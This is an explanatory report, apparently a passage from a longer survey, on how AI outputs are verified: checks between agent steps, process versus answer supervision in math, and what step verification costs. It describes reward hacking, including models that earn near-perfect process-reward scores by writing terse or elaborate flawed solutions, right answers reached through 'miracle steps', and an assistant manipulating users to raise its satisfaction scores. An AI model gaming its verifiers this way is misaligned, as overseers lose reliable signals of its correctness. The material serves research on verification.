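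The researchers compared this system with a single call to the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, under different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% of the questions right and the checked system got 0.1%, because the checked system used up its tokens on planning before it could answer. At 1,500 tokens, the checked system got 24% and the single call 20.6%. At the highest limit, 42,000 tokens, the checked system got about 44% and the single call about 40%.

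Those 4 percentage points can't be attributed to the checks alone, because the checked system also planned its searches, could try several answers and could repair rejected ones. More than half of its answers were still wrong at the highest limit, although the scoring gave no credit for near misses. Recomputation confirms that the arithmetic is right, and source checks confirm that the figures are real. A model can pass both and still give a wrong answer, for example by correctly calculating a company's gross profit margin when the question was about its operating margin.

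A number is easier to trace to its source than a claim in prose. A program can search a document for an exact quotation, but matching words can miss a paraphrase that shares none of them, or find a passage that contains them all but means the opposite. A person or a model usually has to read the source to decide whether it supports the claim.

### Tests between steps

Programmers can run tests after each change instead of waiting for the finished program. They can also check invariants, which are conditions that should hold after every step. For instance, a transfer between two accounts should leave their combined balance unchanged. Authorising tool calls under zero trust is a similar check, but it happens before the step takes effect.

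Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose building such checks into agents at several levels. In one of their examples, an agent has to fix a program whose timestamps lose their time zone. After each edit, the system checks that the edit can be applied, that the file is still valid code and that the relevant tests pass. Each edit passes these checks, but when the system runs all the other tests on the combined edits, three fail because they depend on the old timestamp format. Even if every test passes, the agent may not have solved the problem that the user reported.

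VReAct separates three kinds of component. A gate is a fixed check in ordinary code. A judge is a model used for checks that a gate cannot perform. A guard controls the agent's loop, for example by blocking repeats of an identical action, but does not check correctness.

Afoud and Wu tested part of this design on five difficult questions, each requiring an agent to combine facts from several paragraphs. They ran 47 trials, using a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for every role. The two set-ups without checks produced no answers in ten runs each. Their agents kept calling tools until they reached a step limit or the model's provider cut them off. A set-up with gates and guards answered correctly in eight of its ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Its second attempt at each question exactly repeated the first, so it effectively answered four of the five questions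 correctly.

Gates may not be the reason for this contrast. Agents without checks failed largely by repeating actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that the guard against repetition on its own could have prevented this. They plan to test gates and guards separately.

Afoud and Wu also counted corrections, meaning rejections that led the agent to a different answer that then passed. Gates produced eight of the nine corrections, with no extra calls to a model. But judges had far fewer opportunities to produce corrections, because they ran in only one of the three set-ups that had gates and checked only what the gates had let through. The one correction from a judge came when an agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and Afoud and Wu later wrote a gate for this in three lines of code. They suggest using judges during development to find recurring mistakes, then writing gates to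 catch those mistakes where possible.

### Proving which program ran

Someone who uses a model over the internet has to trust that the provider ran the promised model and not a cheaper one. Trusted hardware offers one kind of evidence: a special chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the operator cannot extract. The user can then compare this fingerprint with that of the expected program. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break the chip's protections.

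A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program ran correctly without relying on a special chip. The operator expresses the program as a large set of equations, runs it, and produces a short proof that the equations hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private data behind it, which could include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

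Both methods can establish that a particular program produced a particular output, but not that the output is right. They could also show that a required check took place. For example, someone without a 500-gigabyte machine could, in principle, verify a short proof that Lean's kernel had run on the Fermat code and accepted it.

### How independent is a check?

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, classifies verifiers by where their standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees.

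| Level | Basis of the check | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own claim | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the problem's text or code | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | An independent standard, such as a known answer, a measurement or the result of running code | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A formal method that can settle one property completely | No answer is missing, for that property |
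| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same throughout that domain |
| L5 | A method for every possible property | Impossible to achieve |

A second model does not count as an independent standard, because it may make the same kinds of mistakes as the first. Safe belongs at two levels because Lean's kernel is at L4, but the statements it checks come from a model, which is at L0. Recomputing a sum falls between L1 and L2, since it confirms that the calculation was done correctly, but not that it was the right one to do.

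One of Yin's tests shows the difference between L2 and L3. A problem had two solutions, a = 0 and a = 2, but the system proposed only a = 2. The answer passed because substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked. Substitution checks only the values proposed, so it could not reveal the missing 0. A program that solved the equation and compared the full sets of solutions could detect the omission.

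A high level on the scale does not make a system accurate. Yin built an agent that split mathematics problems into parts and checked them with symbolic algebra software. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model on its own solved all 20 every time. The agent often divided the problems badly, and the checker then correctly verified the wrong parts. The scale also needs more testing, because other models that applied it to existing verifiers agreed only moderately with Yin's classifications, and no independent people have tried it.

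### Where fixed checks run out

A program can confirm that a report is under 500 words, that its quotations are exact and that its totals add up. These checks don't show whether the report is fair or has left out the most important point. Some of these qualities can be turned into rules that a program can check, but only if someone can say precisely what would satisfy them.

Judgement about the world has a similar limit. Yin places medical diagnosis, fact-checking and legal analysis no higher than L2, because no formal system contains everything that might be relevant. Fixed rules can still help. In a test on fictional patients, Yin used a rule that checked whether a diagnosis had enough supporting information, such as laboratory results. The rule could not determine which illness a patient had. After some adjustment on these cases, it flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including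 one that a human reviewer had missed, and raised no false alarms.

Sometimes the rule is clear but applying it requires a model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI components with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. In a self-driving car, a guard could use ordinary physics to calculate a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. But the guard needs to know where that vehicle is, and the car may depend on AI to detect it, so a correct calculation could still use a wrong position.

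Plans are difficult to check because their quality depends on what happens when they are carried out. VReAct's gates could check that a plan had no duplicate steps and called only tools that existed, but plans that passed still did badly. Adding a planner to the set-up with gates and guards reduced the number of correct runs from eight to one out of ten. A model judge did no better at checking plans. It rejected all five it saw, usually because they did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same, which can't be known before the search is done.

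In one case, the agent had to find the son of an Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England. The agent correctly completed the first step, finding that Ignacio Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The next step produced the wrong navigator, and the step after that was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result, which was a person. The agent settled on James Cook and never reached the right answer, Sebastian Cabot. Each result was of the expected type and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved, so it passed every gate. Afoud and Wu propose another gate that would detect a person where the plan needed a region. It would have stopped this plan, but it would not have stopped one in which the previous step returned the wrong region.

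## In mathematics, does judging steps work better than judging answers?

Mathematics allows an unusually clean comparison of judging steps and judging answers, because people can mark the steps and a program can mark the answers. In studies since 2022, the result has depended on what counts as success. If only the answer matters, the evidence is mixed on which works better, and judging answers costs much less. Judging steps usually helps when the reasoning also has to be sound, although a model trained on step scores can learn to raise them without reasoning any better.

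### The first comparison, on school problems

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. One version learned from answers. It started with five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, so its training covered every line of a solution.

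Each version then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and gave the most common answer. The version trained on answers was wrong on 23.5% of the problems, and the version trained on human solutions on 22.3%. This is a good result for outcome supervision, because the answer to a question is only one to four tokens long, while a full solution is hundreds of tokens long.

The models differed more in their reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answers calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12. People read a sample of solutions with right answers from most of the models and recorded how many had at least one faulty step.

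| Training | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human solutions, then answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
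| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Human solutions, then step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise that 3.8% of right answers from their best process-based method had flawed solutions, compared with 12.4% for what they report as the best result from a model trained directly on answers. The annotators examined only 200 right answers per model, so these figures amount to roughly 8 and 25 flawed solutions. They also often disagreed, so each model's error rate has a range. The low end counts a mistake only if both annotators reported it, and the high end counts it if either did. The two models' ranges overlap.

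The contrast also leaves out a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on answers. Only 3.7% of its right answers had faulty reasoning behind them. The 12.4% figure comes from a model that had seen almost no human solutions. Training on answers was less effective at teaching sound reasoning, but there is little sign that it damaged reasoning a model had already learned from people. With majority voting, adding answer training after imitation raised the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant change.

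Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Surprisingly, its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than they matched the labels it was trained on (77%). It had apparently learned to check steps without being told which ones were right. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. When they trained the answer-only model to raise this reward model's scores, the flawed share fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

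*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 paper, offers an information-theoretic explanation for this kind of result. Suppose a model reads a solution, writes down its thoughts and predicts whether the task succeeded. If the prediction is accurate, and the model could not have made it from superficial features of the solution, the thoughts must contain information about the outcome. If the outcome also depends closely on which steps are correct, the thoughts must contain information about the steps too. Both conditions can fail. Superficial features may be enough to predict the outcome, and a faulty method can give the right answer, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4.

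Uesato and colleagues likewise warn that their finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour may be the easiest way to get a good result. For example, an assistant could increase its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

Sounder reasoning helped even when only the answers mattered. Uesato and colleagues let the system decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. Errors on the remaining questions fell about fivefold for a model trained on human solutions, from 14.1% to 2.7% in one case, but only threefold for the model trained on answers. They suggest that a reward model's confidence is more accurate when the steps are reliable, though they did not test this.

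### Competition problems and more labels

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for judging steps. They left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and compared verifiers by best-of-N selection, scoring only the final answers. This test favoured the outcome reward model, because the process reward model got no credit for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

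The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Lightman and colleagues compared the process reward model with an outcome reward model and a majority vote on 500 of them. The process reward model picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, much more often than the other two, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. The outcome reward model did slightly better than the vote. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model's choices became slightly worse with more candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the model scores highly.

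The result also held on recent exam questions, which the models could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The outcome reward model beat the majority vote only on questions from the American Mathematics Competitions, and did worse than the vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

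However, the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as the process reward model. The process reward model was trained on solutions picked for labelling, most of which were convincing but wrong. Its advantage could have come from the choice of solutions instead of the step labels. Training both models on the labelled solutions would not have been fair either, because only about 14% of them ended in a right answer.

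Lightman and colleagues dealt with this in a smaller experiment. A weaker model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and they trained verifiers on identical solutions with three different kinds of label:

- The first kind marked each step as right or wrong, up to the first mistake.
- The second marked the whole solution as right only if every step was right.
- The third marked the whole solution as right if its final answer was right.

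Having people label so many solutions would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied the first two kinds of label. The step labels produced the best verifier at every amount of data. The second kind of label came next, well ahead of the answer check.

Answer checking approves solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. This comparison separates the effects of those two weaknesses. The second kind of label corrected only the first of them, and it improved results. Step labels corrected both and improved results further, so knowing where a mistake occurs is useful in itself. Lightman and colleagues think this explains most of their result. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains an error, so learning that another one is wrong adds little.

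The labels in this experiment were a large model's judgements, so its mistakes could have affected every verifier trained on them. But the final test compared answers with an answer key, so a verifier could not do well just by agreeing with the large model.

The two studies are compatible. Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on 1,560 labelled solutions, while Lightman and colleagues had 75,000. In the smaller experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Step labels worked better when both kinds were plentiful.

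OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents the result as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI regards process supervision as safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, and here it also performed better. OpenAI said nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

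### The case for training on answers

Training is a harder test of a verifier than choosing among finished solutions, because the model that writes the solutions changes in whatever way raises its score and so keeps producing material that is new to the verifier. DeepSeek gave up on rewarding steps while developing R1, partly because of the risk of reward hacking and partly because steps were hard to define and judge. A rule that compares a boxed answer with the answer key doesn't require defining or judging steps, and it gives the model far less to exploit.

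*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites R1 among the evidence that step feedback may be less necessary than researchers had assumed. The paper also proves a theorem about learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Process supervision gives a reward for every step of a trajectory, while outcome supervision gives only the sum of those rewards.

Their method first finds a reward for each step such that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then passes these estimated rewards to an ordinary learning method that expects a reward at every step. The theorem limits the damage this can do. Take any policy, meaning any way of choosing the next step, and compare the total reward it would really earn on average with the total that the estimated rewards predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most a constant times

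√(H³ × C × log(M/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps in a trajectory, n is the number of recorded trajectories, M is the number of possible reward functions the method considers, and C measures how well the data cover what the policy does. For a given accuracy, the amount of data the bound requires grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. This increase is substantial but modest compared with exponential growth. If each extra step doubled the data needed, 30 more steps would multiply it by about a billion. Methods that receive a true reward for every step also depend on C, which is why Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

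A method could overrate an early step, underrate a later one by the same amount, and still match the trajectory's total. But if many trajectories pass through the same situation, the same opening occurs with different endings, and an error that cancels in one combination shows up in another. An error stays hidden only if it cancels in every combination. For example, if the method overrates every opening by one point and underrates every ending by one point, the totals are all correct even though every step reward is wrong. The learner still picks the best trajectories, so these errors don't reduce the reward it earns.

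The coverage assumption is more demanding than it looks in the formula. C is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes an action there and how often the old policy, which produced the data, did so. If the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action in 10% of its trajectories, and the old policy did so in 1%, the ratio for that action is 10. If the old policy never took the action, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The data must therefore already contain, reasonably often, the actions that a better policy would take.

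This condition is hard to satisfy with a language model. The situation at any point is the entire text so far, and two solutions rarely have identical text up to the same point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO, a method for training language models on people's preferences. If each token counts as an action, covering every situation means covering every whole trajectory, which can be exponentially harder. Their result is more useful where different paths lead to the same situation, as in some robotics tasks.

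The theorem also assumes that the data already exist. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that has to collect its own data by exploring. They give a method that learns efficiently from total rewards under certain conditions, but they also show that totals can be much worse than step-by-step rewards, even when the goal is only to earn reward. They construct a two-step problem in which the reward depends on *d* quantities. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with *d*², while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with *d*.

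Both results are only about earning reward. If right answers are rewarded, striking out the 6s in 16/64 earns full reward, and a policy that always does so on this problem is as good as any other. The theorem does not show that an answer check can detect the faulty method. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the reason in its definition of outcome supervision, under which a step's validity can show only through its effect on results. Checking more answers will therefore never reveal an invalid step that leaves the results unchanged.

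The repeated completion method described earlier scores a step by the chance of reaching the right answer from there. Jia and colleagues also prove that using these chances directly as rewards can lead a model to a worse policy. Using a step's advantage instead is safe. The advantage is the chance of success after taking the step, minus the average chance from the same starting point. A routine step in a nearly finished solution has a high chance of success but an advantage near zero, because success was about as likely before it. Advantages still come from answers, so they too can reward an invalid step that leads to the right answer.

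### Training on right answers with wrong reasoning

By 2025, training on answers was common, and researchers began to examine how it rewarded correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 4 billion parameters that had been trained on answers alone. They sorted its flawed successes into six types. The most common was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another was numerical coincidence, which they illustrate by cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, the model generalised from a few cases, relied on an unproved assumption that happened to be true, or made a mistake that did not affect the answer.

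The sixth type is the miracle step, a jump to a correct result that the earlier steps don't justify. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, the model wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, tested it for *n* = 1 and soon declared it the only solution.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could sometimes produce the answer before working through the problem. They made it answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of flawed success. Lucky guesses don't explain this well, because the competition answers were too varied. Answers memorised during the model's initial training probably contributed, but Mang and colleagues say they found only a correlation.

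As a remedy, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric, or marking scheme, for each problem. A rubric might require a solution to check its conditions or to prove a pattern beyond the first few cases. A small reward model then learned to score whole solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same settings, once rewarding right answers and once using the rubric scores as rewards.

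Each model made 1,024 attempts at every problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model trained on answers produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained on rubrics. The rubric-trained model also reached more correct answers when only the final answer counted. Because the models had so many attempts, these figures show what they could sometimes do, not what a user who asked once would get.

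Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Mistakes that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more places for a small slip. Longer solutions were slightly less likely to be sound, so their scores did not come from length alone.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples, and judged the reasoning in the final test. Mang and colleagues found that Gemini's judgements agreed closely with people's, with an F1 of 0.90, and were not biased towards the rubric-trained model. They could not tell how much of the benefit came from the rubrics and how much from learning from a stronger model. Having Gemini score the steps directly would have settled this, but it would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one. The rubric scores were not fully reliable either, since 17.6% of top-scoring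 solutions were flawed successes.

Models may also learn to search for an answer instead of deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines shortcuts on difficult science questions, conjectures that training on answers encourages this and proposes an experiment to test the idea. Its reasoning is that guessing an answer and testing whether it fits always earns more reward than giving up, and as much as deriving it.

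### When a flawed success is useful

A model that cannot yet solve a problem properly may still learn something from reaching the right answer through flawed reasoning, so punishing every such success may not be the best response. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model to judge right answers from three open models, and it found flawed reasoning in between 20% and 40% of them. They then trained one model on answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed near 30%.

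In a first trial, they treated flawed successes exactly like wrong answers. The model ended up better than one trained on answers alone, but it improved more slowly at the start. FAPO is a compromise with three rewards:

- A right answer with sound reasoning earns 1.
- A right answer with flawed reasoning earns 0.
- A wrong answer earns −1.

The training method compares each solution with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem, and makes those above the average more likely. The effect of the middle reward therefore changes as the model improves. Suppose a weak model writes one sound solution, one flawed success and six wrong solutions. The average reward is −0.625, so the flawed success is above average and the model learns to repeat it. Later, the model might write five sound solutions, one flawed success and two wrong ones. The average is now 0.375, so the flawed success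 is below average and the model learns to avoid it. This change happens automatically when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones.

FAPO needs a verifier that can find the flaws. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models too often flagged errors where there were none, for example when a solution left a fraction unsimplified. They trained a smaller verifier and penalised it more the further its reported error was from the real one, so it could not do well by guessing "flawed" or "sound". With this verifier, the share of flawed solutions fell during training. At nearly every checkpoint, the model also scored higher than one trained on answers alone, both on two years of AIME problems and on a set of difficult science questions.

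The verifier learned from labels produced by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had also judged whether correct answers had flawed reasoning in the first measurements. Model judges often miss such flaws, so the true shares of flawed solutions may be higher than reported, although false alarms would inflate the estimates.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

The results so far suggest that rewarding steps improves reasoning even when it does little for answers, but a small comparison from July 2026 found almost the reverse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the dataset Uesato and colleagues had used. They rewarded steps, answers or a mixture of the two, and kept the other settings the same.

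| Reward | Right answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half steps, half answers | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |

In a study by Palandye and colleagues, rewarding steps gave about 10 percentage points more right answers than rewarding answers. But it did worse on every measure of reasoning, even though the abstract states that it also improved the validity of the steps. Solutions from the model trained on steps were too long and repetitive, and often contained contradictions.

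The design of the reward probably explains much of this. A program compared each step with the calculations in a human solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. The program could confirm that a number was right, but it did not check whether one line followed from another. Solutions lost reward only if they were more than one and a half times as long as the human one. This kind of reward can also penalise a valid method that the human solution did not use. Rewarding "steps only" probably rewarded answers too, because the last calculation in a human solution normally gives the answer.

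Palandye and colleagues based their reasoning measures on only 45 solutions per model, so the figures of 22%, 40% and 60% represent 10, 18 and 27 solutions. The half-billion-parameter model is also far smaller than those people use for serious mathematics. The experiment is best read as a warning that "process supervision" covers very different rewards. Imitating whole human solutions, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues, teaches a model how the steps connect, while matching isolated calculations does not.

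### Learning to exploit step scores

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking directly in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small model on AIME problems using only the scores of process reward models, without checking its answers. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but the model solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The low accuracy is unsurprising because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, but the result shows that process reward scores can become almost perfect while nearly all the answers are wrong.

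The exploit depended on the reward model. One led the model to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning, while the other, built by the Qwen team, led it to write very little. The Qwen reward model checks for the first mistake, and Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score. A text with hardly any claims has hardly any mistakes, so it scores well.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that when a model was trained against reward models, about 43% of the rise in its scores came from using styles they scored highly. Rephrasing the solutions removed that part of the gain. Before this training, the reward models had seemed insensitive to style, because rephrasing ordinary solutions usually changed their scores by less than 0.1.

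In an earlier test, Tiwari and colleagues kept a solution but replaced its question with an unrelated one. The Qwen reward model usually still gave high scores, although it does fairly well at locating mistakes on ProcessBench. A benchmark of ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a verifier will be as a training signal. Training on step scores may also teach a model to write less about its mistakes without making fewer of them, because the scores apply to what it writes.

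Models that judge whole solutions have these weaknesses too. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test on MATH problems in which a language model judging solutions accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two. Checking answers has a clear advantage when a simple rule can do it, but loses much of that advantage when a model has to decide whether an answer is right.

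### Combining the two

*H2R* (2026) describes one defence, which is to give a solution no reward if its answer is wrong, however good the reasoning looks. Without this rule, 34.2% of wrong responses received high process scores. Some of the tasks state the conclusion that the model has to reach, so it could write invalid steps and then copy the conclusion.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, from April 2026, uses a gentler version. Its method, PROGRS, adjusts the step scores of solutions with wrong answers to correct for the reward model's general tendency to overrate them. A wrong solution can still rank above another wrong one if its steps are better, but it no longer gains from sounding fluent. PROGRS also gives less weight to step scores that fluctuate erratically. It improved accuracy on several sets of mathematics problems, and tests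 with parts of the method removed showed that the gains did not come from simply adding step scores.

FAPO applies the same principle but uses a step check only to separate right answers reached by sound reasoning from those reached by flawed reasoning. In all three methods, the answer key limits what a model can gain by fooling the step verifier. A model can still pass off flawed reasoning as sound when its answer is right, but it cannot earn the full reward for a wrong answer. Combining the two checks is therefore more robust than scoring steps alone and more informative than checking answers alone.

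Proofs have no answer key, so they lack this protection. DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues released in November 2025, uses the score from its proof verifier as the reward for a model that writes proofs. The verifier judges steps, but the model being trained receives only one score for the whole proof.

*QED-Nano* (2026) applies a similar approach to a much smaller model, one version of which is first trained on proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote. A grading model marks each finished proof against a scheme for that problem. *QED-Nano* calls this an outcome reward, although the grader has to read the argument to mark it. For proofs, then, judging steps and judging answers differ mostly in how much detail the model gets back.

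The quality of the grader matters more. *QED-Nano* reports that the Qwen3 models tried as graders could not apply all the marking schemes reliably. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model did nearly as well as the 120-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model did more reasoning before giving a mark. If the chosen grader overlooks a gap in a proof, that proof earns the same reward as a complete one, and no answer key will catch the gap. Lean's kernel would reject such a proof, but only if the model wrote its proofs in Lean.

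## Does checking each step make AI agents more reliable, and at what cost?

Checking an agent's steps can make it more reliable, but the gain depends heavily on which steps the verifier checks. In an experiment on 500 coding tasks, a model that checked every one of its own steps more than tripled the cost without solving more tasks. A much smaller verifier that intervened on about one step in thirty solved slightly more tasks and raised the cost by 9%. A simple calculation shows why step checks look far better than this in theory.

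### Fifty steps at 98%

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 98% of the time, mistakes on different steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent's chance of completing the task correctly is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Now suppose a step check catches 80% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one. When it rejects a step, the agent tries again, and the check examines the new attempt too. Of every 1,000 attempts, 980 are right, 16 are wrong and caught, and 4 are wrong and missed. The check accepts 984 attempts, 980 of them right, so the whole task succeeds with probability (980/984)⁵⁰, or about 82%. Each step takes 1,000/984 attempts on average, so the task takes about 51 attempts and 51 checks.

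A final check with the same catch rate triggers a rerun of the whole task if it finds a fault. Of every 1,000 runs, 364 are right and 636 are wrong. The check catches 509 of the wrong runs and misses 127, so it accepts 491 runs, of which 364 (74%) are right. An accepted result therefore takes an average of 1,000/491 ≈ 2.04 runs, or about 102 step attempts.

A perfect final check accepts only correct results, so an agent that reruns the task until it passes always succeeds eventually. This takes about 2.75 runs on average, or about 137 step attempts.

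The step check beats the imperfect final check because it throws away one step at a time instead of fifty. However, it requires 51 checks, compared with about two for the final check. If checking a step takes as much work as taking one, the step check's total work rises to the equivalent of about 102 steps, and it no longer saves work over the final check. A final check may also be more accurate, since it is often easier to tell whether a finished program passes its tests than whether opening a particular file was a good idea. In this example, a final check that caught 87% of wrong results would match the step check's 82%.

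### When the assumptions fail

False alarms do little damage if the agent can try again. If the step check also rejected 10% of correct steps, the success rate would fall only to 80%, and the number of attempts would rise to 56. False alarms matter much more if each one stops the run and requires a person to step in. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, about 40% of flawless runs would stop at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

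The agent also has to be able to try again. A step check can prevent a wrong email only if the check happens before the agent sends the email, and the agent can't rerun a task after a failed final check if nobody can undo the effects of the first run.

Retries help less if the agent repeats its mistakes. If half of all retries after a caught error are also wrong, the agent recovers from about 83% of caught errors, and the success rate falls to 72%. If every retry repeats the error, the check rejects the same wrong step until it accepts it by mistake, and the success rate returns to 36%.

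The catch rate may also be lower than it looks. A verifier that catches 80% of errors in general might catch only 40% of this agent's errors, because both rely on the same model and miss the same kinds of errors. The success rate would then be 54%.

| Check | Successful tasks | Step attempts | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 50 | 0 |
| Each step, catching 80% of errors | 82% | 51 | 51 |
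| The same, with 10% false alarms | 80% | 56 | 56 |
| The same, with no false alarms but half of retries wrong | 72% | 51 | 51 |
| Each step, catching 40% of errors | 54% | 50 | 50 |
| Final result, catching 80% of errors | 74% | 102 | 2 |
| Final result, catching all errors | 100% | 137 | 3 |

An outside standard can help a verifier that runs on the same model as the agent. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, had agents diagnose three abdominal diseases from hospital records, then had the same model rate each step. The ratings significantly distinguished runs that would end in a right diagnosis from those that would end in a wrong one when they were based on a clinical guideline for the proposed diagnosis, but not when they were based on the model's own knowledge.

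Their system, GLEAN, combines the ratings into an estimate of the chance that the diagnosis is right. When the larger of their two models wrote 16 diagnoses per patient and GLEAN chose one, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 78.3%. Choosing the most common diagnosis instead gave 70.0%. GLEAN can also run extra checks when its estimate is uncertain, such as comparing the patient's record with guidelines for competing diagnoses. Most of the benefit came from rechecking a fairly small share of the cases.

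### A comparison on 500 coding tasks

Coding is a good field for comparing checks because tests can show whether the finished program works. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent has to write a patch that passes tests it can't see. The main agent ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7 and took an average of 46 steps per task.

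They compared three ways of using a verifier:

- **Finished runs:** the agent does the whole task three times, and the verifier picks one run.
- **Every step:** the agent proposes three actions at each step, and the verifier picks one before the agent carries it out.
- **Selected steps:** the agent proposes one action, and a small verifier scores it. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. If not, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier picks the best.

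The small verifier is a version of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. To train it, the researchers took 500 successful runs by stronger agents and sampled several possible actions at points in those runs. They carried out each action, and GPT-5.6 scored the actions using the results. The small verifier learned from 30,000 of these scores to predict what an action would do and how much it would help.

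The table gives the share of tasks solved, the spread across runs, and the cost relative to using no verifier. It also gives results for a second agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| What the verifier judges | Verifier | MiniMax: solved | Cost | DeepSeek: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
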